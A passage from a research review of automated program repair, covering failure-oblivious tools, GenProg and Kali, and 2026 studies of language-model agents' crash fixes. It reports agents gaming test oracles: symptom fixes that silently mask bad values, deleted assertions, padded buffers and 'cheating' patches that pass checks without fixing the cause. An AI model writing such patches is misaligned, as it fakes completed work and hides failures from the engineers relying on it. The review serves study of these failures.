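| Leaves a function that returns nothing | 1 |

At least one strategy worked for 10 of the 11 bugs, where "worked" meant only that no further exception followed. Trying all nine strategies on each bug made 99 runs. In 25 of them the strategy could not apply, for example because no suitable object existed. Of the other 74, 42 ended without an exception, and in 32 the program hit another null or a different exception later. In one case, skipping a line left a geometric object without one of its parts, and the program crashed when it needed that part.

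In a larger experiment, Cornu and colleagues deleted the null checks from three programs, causing 519 test failures, and NPEfix turned 318 of them into passes. Some of these passes are weak evidence of a correct repair. In one program, abandoning the function made 82 of 89 failing tests pass, which the researchers attributed partly to tests that barely checked the output.

Durieux, Cornu and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Patch Generation for Null Pointer Exceptions using Metaprogramming*, extended the collection to 16 bugs and used a stricter oracle, which required the test that reproduced the bug to pass, including any assertions at its end. Of 273 candidate patches, 175 (64%) passed, and 14 of the 16 bugs had at least one passing patch. They warned that passing patches might still be wrong but did not count how many were correct.

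One NPEfix case shows how a patch can pass a test and still lose data. A mathematics library groups points by adding each one to the nearest cluster. If a point is extremely far away, the search for the nearest cluster returns null, and the program crashes when it tries to add the point. NPEfix found four candidate patches. One left the function early, which caused a division by zero later. The other three passed the test, one by skipping the line that crashed and two by putting the point into a new cluster that the program never used. All three drop the point from the result without reporting an error. The defect is in the search for the nearest cluster, which none of the patches changes.

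### Trying every combination

Suppressing one null error can cause another, which the program must then suppress too. Durieux, Hamadi and colleagues (2017) followed these chains to the end for the same 16 bugs in *Exhaustive Exploration of the Failure-oblivious Computing Search Space*. At each null error, their program tried every available strategy and continued running. Each complete chain of choices counted as one sequence.

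They found 53,298 sequences, of which 8,460 (15.9%) satisfied the oracle. One bug accounts for 51,785 of the sequences and 7,708 of the successes. Without that bug, about half of the sequences passed (752 of 1,513). At least one sequence passed for 15 of the 16 bugs. Three bugs needed more than one suppression. Two of them needed two in a row, and the bug with the most sequences needed seven or eight. After that many suppressions, the program is behaving very differently from what its author planned, even if the test passes.

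The success rates depend on how strict the tests were. For 14 of the 16 bugs, the test checked more than the absence of exceptions, but the researchers found that some of the assertions in these tests were much weaker than others. The figures also differ between their two papers. For a bug in a library of utility functions, both papers list 28 options, but all 28 passed in the 2018 paper and only one passed in the 2017 paper. For a bug in the mathematics library, 14 of 16 options passed in the 2018 paper and none of 14 passed in the 2017 paper. Both papers describe keeping the tests' assertions, so a change in assertions does not seem to explain the differences, and the overall pass rates are best read as rough.

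Some of the suppressions were correct. One bug occurred when a geometry function tried to find the intersection of two lines that did not cross. The library's developers fixed it by adding a null check that returns null from the function, which is one of NPEfix's strategies. Null was a meaningful answer there, and the test required it. The same edit in a function that looks up a user's permissions could be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the caller interprets null.

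### Catching every exception on purpose

*TRIPLEAGENT* (Zhang and Monperrus, 2018) covers exceptions in general rather than only null errors. The system deliberately causes exceptions at one place in the code at a time and checks whether the program survives. It then wraps a function somewhere between the exception and its existing handler in a broad catch that silences every exception, and repeats the test. It was tested on two programs. TTorrent, which downloads files, had to produce a file with the correct checksum, a number computed from the file's contents that reveals any change. HedWig, an email server, had to accept an email and return it unaltered.

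TTorrent had 1,046 places where an exception could occur. It initially tolerated any number of exceptions at 108 of them, and a broad catch in the right function raised that to 333. A checksum is a much stricter test than the absence of a crash, so the suppression did no damage for this one task. The gains were smaller in HedWig, where 32 places became fully tolerant.

HedWig also produced the clearest failure. When the system silenced an exception in a function that reads mailbox records from a database, the server stored an incorrect record, which interfered with later experiments. Zhang and Monperrus noticed because they sent and fetched an ordinary email after every trial to check that the server still worked. The argument for failure-oblivious servers depends on the assumption that an error in one request seldom affects the next, which does not hold when a database stores the wrong result.

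The HedWig experiment also involved an access decision, because fetching the email requires logging in. But the system always logged in with the right account, so the experiment could not have detected a silenced exception that let in somebody with the wrong password. Zhang and Monperrus noted more generally that a function that can safely silence exceptions under one workload may break something under a broader one.

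### GenProg and Kali

Test-driven repair tools had the more ambitious aim of removing the bug. GenProg, the best known of them, changes a C program by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests, and keeps changing the more successful versions until one passes every test. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, used the same kinds of edits with different search methods, and their developers reported similar success.

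Qi and colleagues obtained the patches and reran them. Most failed the tests they had supposedly passed. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | | 27 | 3 |

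Many of the false successes came from the way the tests decided what counted as a pass. For libtiff, a library that handles TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked whether the program reported a normal exit but not whether the image it produced was correct. PHP's test script is itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. The surrounding code then checked only a part of the exit status that can remain zero when a program crashes. GenProg could therefore record a pass for a patch that broke PHP so badly that the test script crashed.

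Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 had the same effect as a single edit that deleted a statement or block, or inserted a command to return or exit. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a tool that only deletes code, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early with 0, −1 or null. It considers fewer than 1,700 patches for each bug. If one passes the tests, Kali typically finds it within tens of minutes; otherwise, it typically searches for several hours before stopping. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the tools it imitated. Qi and colleagues suggested using its patches as clues rather than as fixes, since they often pointed to the exact line the developers had changed.

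Kali's early returns closely resemble NPEfix's strategy of leaving the function. Cornu and colleagues counted such an edit as a repair if the program then kept running without an exception, while Qi and colleagues counted it as wrong if they could write a test that it failed. Qi and colleagues wrote such a test for every incorrect GenProg patch, which makes their verdicts unusually well supported. Their sample is weaker, because it is a single set of 105 bugs, 36 of which were actually deliberate changes to what a program did.

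Some patches removed security checks as well as features. Libtiff had a check against integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The check contained a mistake, and in one test it rejected good input. No test included bad input that it should have rejected. The tools removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. In another program, they removed an overcautious check that had prevented a buffer overflow. Strictly speaking, these patches don't fail open, since no check remains that could fail to complete. But they let dangerous data through, and they passed for the same reason as the fail-open login patch, because the tests never included a user or input that the program should refuse.

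Some deletions simply suppressed an error. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unrecognized setting. The developers fixed this by adding support for the new settings. The tools' patches instead removed the check, so the server started anyway. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that this might help keep a server available. It would also hide a misspelt setting from the administrator, which matters if the setting restricts access.

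Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches for the bugs it had patched incorrectly. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran the tool on those bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of them, all incorrect. After they added a test for each of those two bugs, it produced no patches. In the earlier selection example, an added test raised the share of correct patches because the pool contained some. GenProg's pool apparently contained none for these bugs, or its search could not reach them. Stricter tests could reject deletions that had previously passed as fixes, but correct fixes required a tool that could generate them.

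### Banning suspicious edits

If wrong patches tend to look alike, developers can program a tool to avoid them. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), Tan, Yoshida and colleagues examined patches from GenProg and from SPR, a newer tool that mainly adds and alters conditions. They judged 3 of GenProg's 53 patches and 12 of SPR's 40 correct, and the rest plausible but incorrect. SPR's better record shows that a tool with a wider choice of edits could find more real fixes. But 39% of SPR's plausible patches disabled code by adding a condition that could never be true.

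From these patches they derived seven kinds of edit to forbid, which they called anti-patterns:

- deleting a return, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function
- deleting an `if` statement, a `switch` or a loop
- deleting the only statement in a block
- deleting an assignment whose result a following `if` tests
- deleting the update that lets a loop finish
- inserting an early return or jump, except at the end of a block
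- adding a condition that is always true or always false.

Several of their examples are clear cases of error suppression. One libtiff function prints a message that a file is not in the expected format and then exits. GenProg deleted the exit, so the program printed the message and kept running, like the function in the first section that logged a bad signature and installed the update anyway. Another candidate patch deleted the line that set a function's result to 1, its code for failure. In PHP, SPR inserted an early return just before the line that reports an invalid position in a string, so the report never appeared.

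Tan and colleagues added the bans to both tools and tested them on 86 bugs from 12 programs. The tools then removed less functionality, identified the right line or function more often, and finished sooner. The researchers valued the bans mainly because the resulting patches gave developers better hints about where the bug was, and did not present the bans as a substitute for a better oracle.

*Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, a follow-up from 2020, applied similar bans to a Java version of GenProg. Across 14 bugs, the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29, and the average repair took 22.6% less time. The drop in patches is an improvement only if the missing ones were mostly wrong, which the count alone doesn't show.

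Bans on particular edits can miss suppression that takes another form. The seven rules came from patches to C programs, and C has no exceptions, so none of the rules forbids adding a broad catch that returns a default value. Such bans can also reject correct patches. The geometry bug needed an early return, and for two of the three bugs that Kali fixed correctly, the developers' own fix also just deleted an `if` statement.

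## Expert review of crash fixes written by language models

GenProg could make only a narrow range of edits, so its bad patches were easy to recognize on inspection. A language model can write any code, including the bounds checks and input validation that a correct fix often needs. Its bad patches can look much like its good ones, and running them may not reveal the difference. Several groups of researchers in 2026 therefore had people read patches written by language models and sort them by what the code did.

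### What automatic checks could not distinguish

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tested four repair tools on the same 178 vulnerabilities from 30 open-source C and C++ projects. All four tools used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the differences between them came from the surrounding software. One tool, Codex, is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, a program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands until the model ends the task. Kumushi, the researchers' own tool, runs many variants of the crashing input, ranks the functions that might contain the defect, and shows the model the top 20 before the model edits anything. The other two, PatchAgent and LoopRepair, are earlier research tools.

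Each bug came with a PoC and a report from AddressSanitizer, which stops a program at an invalid memory access and lists the chain of function calls that led there. The report shows where the program crashed, but the defect may be in a function that returned long before the crash and so does not appear in the list.

After a patch was applied, the rebuilt program had to process the PoC without crashing, pass the project's existing tests, and then run through 12 hours of fuzzing without a crash. In fuzzing, a tool repeatedly alters the PoC to look for other inputs that cause a crash.

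| Tool | No usable patch | Failed only the fuzzing | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 |
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 |

LoopRepair depended on an analysis program that produced usable output for only 5 of the 178 bugs. Codex and Kumushi were nearly tied, but the checks could not show whether their patches were equally good.

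Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students, each with more than a year of experience in vulnerability research. Three of them judged each of the 305 plausible patches from Codex and Kumushi. Raters first ran the proof of concept (PoC) and worked out the root cause, then labelled each patch without knowing which tool had written it or how the other raters had labelled it. The majority label became the final one. Raters could consult the developers' own fix but did not have to treat it as correct, because developers also often fix only a symptom.

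The raters classed 248 patches as root-cause fixes and 57 (19%) as symptom fixes. Codex wrote 34 of the symptom fixes (22% of its plausible patches) and Kumushi wrote 23 (15%). These figures probably understate how often the two tools left a defect in place, because the raters did not see the 44 patches that failed only the fuzzing. For each of those patches, fuzzing had found another input that still crashed the patched program.

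### Nine kinds of symptom fix

Wang and colleagues then read the 57 symptom fixes and sorted them into nine types. They did not record whether each patch reported the error to the calling code, so the last column below is inferred only from their definitions of the types.

| Type | What the patch does | Codex | Kumushi | Does the caller learn of the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Puts a check around the operation that crashed | 13 | 7 | Depends on the check |
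| Downstream guard | Protects one piece of code that uses a bad value, and leaves the code that produces it | 4 | 5 | Depends on the check |
| Value masking | Forces a bad value into range, or replaces it with a default or a dummy object | 4 | 4 | No |
| Corrupt-state tolerance | Works around corrupted data after the program has created it | 4 | 4 | Usually not |
| Trigger block | Blocks inputs that resemble the PoC | 3 | 0 | Probably, for those inputs |
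| Incomplete coverage | Fixes one route to the crash and leaves another open | 2 | 1 | Depends on the fix |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps an object in memory so that a later use of it does not crash | 2 | 1 | No |
| Wrong location | Changes code that did not cause the crash | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that never triggers or tests the wrong condition | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
| *Total* | | *34* | *23* | |

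Value masking is the plainest form of error suppression, like the credit limit of 1000 in the first section. Corrupt-state tolerance and lifetime masking usually suppress the error too, since the program continues as if its data were sound. Guards are harder to classify because a crash-site guard can either fail closed by returning an error or silently skip the operation, like the two guards on the list of rules in the first section. A trigger block may also fail closed, but only for inputs that resemble the PoC.

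Between 19 and 48 of the 305 patches, or about 6% to 16%, would count as error suppression. The low figure assumes that every guard reported its error, and the high figure assumes that none did. The range is rough, but all of it is below the 19% rate of symptom fixes, so that rate should not be used as the rate of error suppression.

### Three bugs, patch by patch

Libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, had a bug in its decoder for a compressed format that stores sound in blocks. The file's header gives the block size. Each block starts with 4 bytes per audio channel, and the decoder processes the rest in rounds of another 4 bytes per channel. This works only if the rest divides evenly into rounds. In a stereo file, each round takes 8 bytes, so a block size of 1,020 bytes leaves 4 bytes over after 126 rounds. The loop runs a full 127th round anyway and writes past the end of the memory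 set aside for the sound.

The condition that must hold, which programmers call an *invariant*, is that the block size minus the opening bytes is a multiple of 4 times the number of channels. Codex worked this out. After reading the decoding loop and the function that processes the header, it stated the missing check explicitly. It then read more of the surrounding code, including the encoder and the functions for jumping to another point in the file, and the check disappeared from its plan. The final patch rejects only blocks that are too small to hold the opening bytes. For everything else it relies on guards inside the loop. In simplified form, the two tools' main changes were:

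```c
// Codex, in the decoding loop
if (i < total) samples[i] = next_sample();

// Kumushi, where the header is read
if ((block_size - 4 * channels) % (4 * channels) != 0)
    return BAD_BLOCK_SIZE;
```

The Codex patch discards any write that does not fit, much as the failure-oblivious compiler of 2004 did automatically. A program that opens the damaged file can then receive faulty audio without an error. Kumushi's patch makes the library reject the file and report the reason.

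Wang and colleagues say the extra code drew the model's attention away from the right check. The order of events fits this explanation, but one run cannot rule out others, such as the model avoiding a check that might reject files that used to play. Both patches passed all the automatic checks, so those checks gave Codex no reason to prefer the stricter fix.

The second case, in the XML library libxml2, shows how fine the raters' distinctions could be. When the parser cannot get enough memory, it stops and sets its reading position to an empty string. A function that reads names may then move the position back one character, to before the start of the string, and the program crashes when another function reads from there.

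Codex and Kumushi both patched the function that moves the position back. Codex made it return null if the parser has already marked itself as finished, and added a later step that resets a bad position. Kumushi stopped the function from moving the position back past the start of the string. The raters called the Codex patch corrupt-state tolerance because the position can still go wrong if the parser has given up but not yet marked itself as finished. They called the Kumushi patch a root-cause fix because its limit always applies.

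That reasoning is sound, but Kumushi's patch also forces a bad value into range, which is close to the definition of value masking. Neither tool changed the code that leaves the parser pointing at an empty string. The patches hardly differ in what the caller receives, since both versions of the function return null once the parser is marked as finished. The raters judged whether the bad state could still arise, and a patch can rate well by that criterion whether or not it reports anything to the caller.

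Codex did better on a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby translates a program into compact numbered instructions, called bytecode, and then executes them. For one unusual expression, the translator replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the destination of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and mruby executed data as if it were instructions. Thousands of steps later, it read past the end of a table. Kumushi's patch checked the position in the table before reading from it, which stopped the crash but left mruby executing the wrong instructions. Codex wrote a program to display the bytecode, found that the jump was off by one byte, and corrected the translator.

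### How reliable the ratings are

Pairs of raters agreed on the label 81% of the time for Codex patches and 86% of the time for Kumushi patches. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most patches were root-cause fixes. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 0 for random agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was moderate, at 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi. If nearly all ratings used one of two labels, the three student raters were unanimous on roughly 70% to 80% of the patches. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on 62%. Unanimity is harder to reach with five people, so the students seem to have been about as consistent as professionals, and the difficulty probably lies in the task.

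By the same arithmetic, at least one rater dissented on about 75 of the 305 patches, while the two tools differ by only 11 symptom fixes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant. Their bug-by-bug comparison gives a stronger result. On the 144 bugs that both tools patched plausibly, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0065). But the raters may have preferred a patch for its more precise check or fewer unrelated edits, so their preference does not show that the other patch hid an error. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures for the nine types, which makes the smaller counts in the table especially uncertain.

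The comparison also does not show why Kumushi did better. Besides the ranked list of functions, Kumushi gave the model written guidelines on what makes a good fix, which Codex did not receive. Under these guidelines, the model was to reject invalid input instead of forcing it into range, guard the crash site only as a last resort, and never fix a bug by enlarging a buffer. Among the root-cause fixes, the tools differed most clearly in the number of patches that validate input where it enters the program. Kumushi wrote 12 of these and Codex wrote 4. Wang and colleagues credit the ranking for this difference, but the instruction to reject invalid input could also explain it. Kumushi also cost $4.02 per bug on average, against $0.86 for Codex. Running Codex with the same guidelines would have helped to separate these explanations.

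All 178 bugs were crashes in C and C++ programs, and most were memory errors. Five of the bugs were in hostap and krb5, which handle Wi-Fi and network logins, but the study does not report whether any patch changed who could log in. The study also included no Python or Java programs, where a broad exception handler is the easiest way to suppress a crash.

### Symptom fixes in other studies

The same problem appears in newer models' fixes for harder bugs. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies outside the chain of calls in the crash report. They examined patches that stopped the original crash but failed stricter checks of security and behaviour. The most common problem was a guard near the crash, such as a bounds check, a null check or an early return.

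| Agent and model | Stopped the crash but failed stricter checks | Of these, local guards |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 41 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 47 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 39 |

Guards made up slightly more than half of the failures for models from three different companies, so the pattern is not specific to one company's training. Guards were 20% to 24% of all patches that stopped the original crash. That is close to the 22% of Codex patches that Kumushi's raters called symptom fixes, but Shen and colleagues deliberately chose bugs for which a guard near the crash is usually wrong, so their figure would probably be lower for ordinary bugs.

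Another mruby bug from their work shows how a fix can turn a crash into a silent failure. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby packs them into a single array. Because of a mistake in the translator, mruby sometimes failed to pack them when there were exactly 15. The code that received them still expected an array, so it treated the first argument as one and read invalid memory. The developers corrected the translator. An agent instead added a check that the first argument is an array, which prevents the crash when it is not. If the caller's first argument happens to be an array, the check passes and mruby uses that array's contents as the whole argument list. The program then computes an answer from the wrong data and reports no error.

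Other failed patches removed functionality, as GenProg's had. NDPI is a library that inspects network traffic. The repair agent Buttercup, running GPT-5.6 Sol, prevented an overflow in it by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. A monitoring system built on the patched library could miss part of the traffic without reporting an error.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, tested three repair tools with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. They took 1,702 patches that had passed every available test, including the tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, and compared them with the developers' patches. They judged that 172 (10%) evaded a check that programmers had put in to catch mistakes, instead of solving the problem. Some of these patches deleted a failing assertion. Others changed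 a variable just before the assertion to make its condition true, or allocated far more memory than the program needed so that a bad access would land somewhere harmless. The anti-patterns of 2016 would have banned the deletions but not the other two methods.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 1,250 patches that passed the older tests but failed the developers' new ones. They attributed 515 to a wrong root cause, 680 to a violation of the program's specification and 55 to poor coding. These labels give little indication of whether a patch suppressed an error. "Wrong root cause" meant that the patch changed a different function from the developers' patch. Their example is a null check in Python's own source code that raises an error and returns a failure code, so it doesn't hide the failure from the caller.

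In the main example of a specification violation, the patch fails closed. PHP's `range` function lists the numbers between two limits. It should accept a mixture of numbers and text, converting `'0'` to 0, but a bug made it crash on `range(9.9, '0')`. A repair tool's patch raised an error unless both limits were text. This stopped the crash and gave the caller a clear message. But failing closed protects a program from bad data only if the patch identifies that data correctly, and this patch made PHP refuse a valid request.

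*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes three common kinds of bad patch for Linux kernel crashes but gives no counts. One returns early to avoid the failing code. Another, which the paper calls a "silent error", sets a variable to a valid value when the function should have returned an error code. The third stops the crash but leaves related data or error handling inconsistent.

An experiment in the same work bears on the earlier argument about rewards. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro tried to fix kernel crashes with and without a tool that rebuilt the kernel and reran the crashing input. The tool raised the share of crashes it stopped from 58% to 75%, but the share of its patches that matched the developers' fix stayed at 15%. A language model judged which patches matched, and a correct patch can differ from the developers', so some of the additional patches that stopped crashes may be correct.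 The model was the same in both conditions, so an agent can drift towards suppression while working on a single bug, without further training.

Human reviewers also found many wrong patches for bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated bug finding and repair organized by the American defence research agency DARPA. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, automatic checks accepted 53 patches from Claude Code, of which experts found 20 wrong, and 57 from a simpler agent called MultiRetrieval, of which they found 26 wrong. The reasons included suppressed crashes, incomplete fixes and subtle changes in behaviour, but the review does not count the patches under each. A common mistake with infinite loops was to stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting what kept it running. A document reader with such a patch might return the first part of a file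 as though it were the whole.

### Patching the crash site on purpose

Most of this research treats a patch at the crash site as a failure, but Zheng, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fixing 7,400 Bugs for 1$* that it can be a sensible first step. Finding a root cause can take a long time, and an attacker may be able to use the bug in the meantime. One of their examples is a crash in igraph, a library for analysing networks, caused by a wrong option in the program's build instructions. Reading the functions in the crash report would not have revealed this cause.

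They distinguish three levels of repair. At the lowest, the program detects the fault and stops before it can do damage. At the next, the failing function returns an error to its caller, and the program keeps running. At the highest, the patch removes the root cause. Continuing silently after a fault is not one of the levels. The lowest level follows the security guide for Google's Chrome browser, which recommends adding a `CHECK` statement that deliberately crashes the browser if a condition is false. This turns an exploitable bug into a controlled crash while developers look for the cause.

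Their tool, WILLIAMT, automates this for four kinds of memory error. Ordinary code finds the crashing line in the AddressSanitizer report and chooses a template. The language model only fills in the names of the relevant variables. For an access outside a block of memory, the result looks roughly like this:

```c
void check_bounds(char *start, size_t size, char *p) {
    if (p < start || p >= start + size)
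        exit(0);                           // stop the program
}

check_bounds(buf, sizeof(buf), &buf[i]);   // new line
sum += buf[i];                             // the line that crashed
```

A second template stops the program if it is about to use memory that it has already released.

With GPT-4o, WILLIAMT produced a plausible patch for 46.1% of 358 bugs, compared with 54.5% for CodeRover-S, an agent that uses the same model to look for the root cause. To count as plausible, a patch only had to stop the PoC from crashing the program. WILLIAMT tried one patch per bug at an average cost of about a quarter of a cent, while CodeRover-S could make up to 18 attempts and cost 93 cents. The tools often succeeded on different bugs, so running WILLIAMT first and CodeRover-S on the remainder fixed 60 more bugs than CodeRover-S alone. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Later agents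 stop far more crashes, so the reasons to use WILLIAMT are now more its low price and predictable edits than its success rate.

Many of the plausible patches were imprecise. Zheng and colleagues examined all 165 and found that 70 stopped the program earlier than necessary when it ran on the PoC. They judged that 39 of the other 95 might also stop the program on valid input. The remaining 56 patches, which covered 16% of the bugs, appeared to intervene only when something was wrong.

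Stopping is still usually safer than continuing silently when an attacker may control the bad data. The worst outcome of a deliberate stop is known, because the program simply becomes unavailable, and anyone who can send the PoC can make it unavailable again. That matters little if the program converts one image at a time, but a great deal if it is a server that thousands of people depend on. The worst outcome of continuing depends on all the code that runs afterwards. In the earlier experiments, that code protected Sendmail but not HedWig. Returning an error is better than stopping or continuing silently if the calling code handles the error properly, because only the bad request fails.

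Engineers also need to know when a patch has stopped the program, and WILLIAMT's templates can hide this by calling `exit(0)`, which by convention reports success to the operating system. Crash monitors may record nothing unusual, and the engineers who were supposed to use the extra time to find the root cause may never learn that the check triggered. Calling C's `abort` function would stop the program at the same point and record a crash. But an oracle that checks only whether the program still crashes on the PoC could then reject the patch, even though it had blocked the attack and reported it.

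## What further attacks and tests find in accepted patches

A patch that stops one crashing input may leave the defect reachable by another. Researchers look for such patches by attacking the repaired program again, comparing it with the developers' own fixed version, or reading the patch. These methods find many wrong patches, but none directly measures error suppression. A successful second attack shows that the defect is still reachable, but not whether the patch hid an error. A patch can also hide an error and survive every further attack. The Codex patch for libsndfile, which discarded sound samples that did not fit, survived 12 hours of fuzzing.

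### From a stopped crash to a correct fix

For models from early 2025, stopping a crash was a poor guide to whether a patch was correct. Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ bugs found by fuzzing, and tried a simple repair tool on 113 of the easier ones. The tool gave a model the crash report and the functions named in it, and prompted the model to rewrite one of those functions. It then built the program and replayed the crashing input, and the model could try again if either step failed. Each model stopped the crash for about 60% of the bugs, but only 5% to 11% of the bugs had a patch that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix.

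The comparison, called differential testing, runs the two repaired programs on many inputs and checks whether a function that calls the patched code has the same arguments, local variables and return value in both. This can expose suppression that a crash test misses. For example, if the developers' version returns an error code and the model's version returns zero, neither program crashes, but the return values differ.

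Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models, stopped the crash for 73 bugs, and 44 of those patches survived the fuzzing. Security experts read these 44 and accepted only 5. Differential testing passed all 5, but it also passed 7 of the 39 that the experts rejected.

Meta describes some of the wrong patches as "cheating", meaning that they change or remove code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. Some of these patches probably suppressed errors, but Meta did not count how many. Cheating was more common when the tool prompted the model to try again in the same conversation. The tool was also partly responsible because it instructed the model to assume that the cause was in one of the functions in the crash report. When the cause was elsewhere, the model could do little more than prevent the crash.

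Meta suggests letting the model say that it cannot fix a bug, and using the benchmark's tools to supply a reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward were based only on the build and the crash replay, all 73 patches would have counted as successes.

### Attacking each accepted patch

Unlike a fuzzer, which alters inputs without understanding the patch, an attacker can read the patch and look for what it missed. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent does this while another makes the repairs. The attacking agent first writes a working exploit for a known vulnerability, and the repairing agent changes the program until the exploit fails. The attacking agent then studies the patched program and tries to exploit the same vulnerability in another way. The final patch must also block each new exploit that works, and the cycle repeats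 up to four times.

An ordinary program, rather than either agent, runs each exploit and records one of three results: the attack succeeded, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive because of a timeout, a failed build or some other fault. An inconclusive run never counts as blocked. If it did, a broken test setup could make a vulnerable program look repaired. This would be the same mistake as in the login handler, which treated a timeout as "not revoked".

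The researchers tried the system on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. It found 68 such bypasses in all, and in four runs it was still finding them in the last round. With three other models, between 31% and 47% of runs had a bypass.

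The system rejected exact repeats of an earlier attack, but it did not check whether a new attack differed in substance or only re-encoded the same input. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a substantively different bypass. But even a re-encoded attack shows that the defect is still reachable.

People wrote 390 more exploits, which the agents never saw, to test whether the extra rounds produced better patches. The developers' official fixes stop 324 of them, but the other 66 still work. The table gives the average share of these hidden exploits that the final patches blocked, counting zero for any vulnerability that a method failed to patch.

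| Hidden exploits | One repair, no exploit supplied | Repair against one exploit | Repair with repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the official fix (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Not stopped by the official fix (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single repair. The repeated attacks improved the first score for 10 vulnerabilities and the second for 7, so at most 17 of the 41 bypassed patches came to block more of the hidden exploits. Many of the bypasses must have used routes that the hidden exploits covered only partly or not at all.

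Showing an agent an exploit can also lead it to write a narrower patch. For a flaw in the Java library Hutool, the agent that saw no exploit wrote a patch that blocked four of the five hidden exploits stopped by the official fix. The agent that had to block a particular exploit repaired only the path that exploit used, and its patch blocked one of the five. The attacker found no bypass, so the later rounds never corrected the patch.

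Human developers make similar mistakes. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder that the user had chosen. The developers added a check in 2016, which in simplified form was:

```java
if (!path.startsWith("/tmp/x/target"))
    reject(entry);
```

This check compares only characters, so it accepts the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters but leads to a different folder. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by also comparing the slash after the folder's name. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. That is close to the 41% for the agent's patches, but the two figures come from different searches, so they do not show that the agent did as well as the developers.

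The plexus-utils check ran to completion and gave the wrong answer, so it suppressed no error and did not fail open in this report's sense. The same is probably true of many other bypassed patches. Most of the Java vulnerabilities let an attacker reach forbidden files or inject scripts or code. The vulnerable program does what the attacker asks without reporting an error, so a patch has no error to suppress.

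Suppression is more likely in the 41 C and C++ cases, most of which are memory errors, but Iranmanesh and colleagues did not classify patches by whether they suppress errors. Their test checks only whether the attack had its effect, so it would also count thorough suppression as a success. The share of suppressing patches is therefore unknown, both among the 41 that the attacker bypassed and among those it did not.

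Two people also reviewed each patch that had passed the automatic checks, which required it to block every known attack and pass the regression tests. They looked for problems such as unintended changes in behaviour and weakened security code, and rejected one of Haiku's patches and 26 from GPT-5.6-luna, another model.

LoopRepair, one of the tools in the Kumushi comparison, did poorly against the hidden exploits. It accepts a patch if the program survives a single crashing input. In this test, it produced patches for 30 of 40 C and C++ bugs. Of the 29 patches that the researchers could score, 10 blocked every hidden exploit that the official fix stops, 6 blocked some, and 13 blocked none. Those 13 are probably symptom fixes, since related inputs still triggered the error, although some bugs had only one hidden exploit.

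### Patches that block too little or too much

An oracle made only of attacks would accept a program that refused all input, so reviewers need to look for patches that are too restrictive as well as those that aren't restrictive enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted both for two repair tools in *ContraFix*.

Their own tool makes small changes to the crashing input until it has one version that still crashes the program and another that runs the same code safely. It then compares the program's variables in the two runs. Suppose the program is about to read from a block with a capacity of 16, and it reads item 15 in the safe run but item 16 in the crashing run. Items are numbered from zero, so the missing condition is probably that the item number must be less than the capacity. The tool gives this condition to the model that writes the patch. It accepts the patch if the patched program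 builds, no longer crashes on the original input or its crashing variants, and passes the regression tests.

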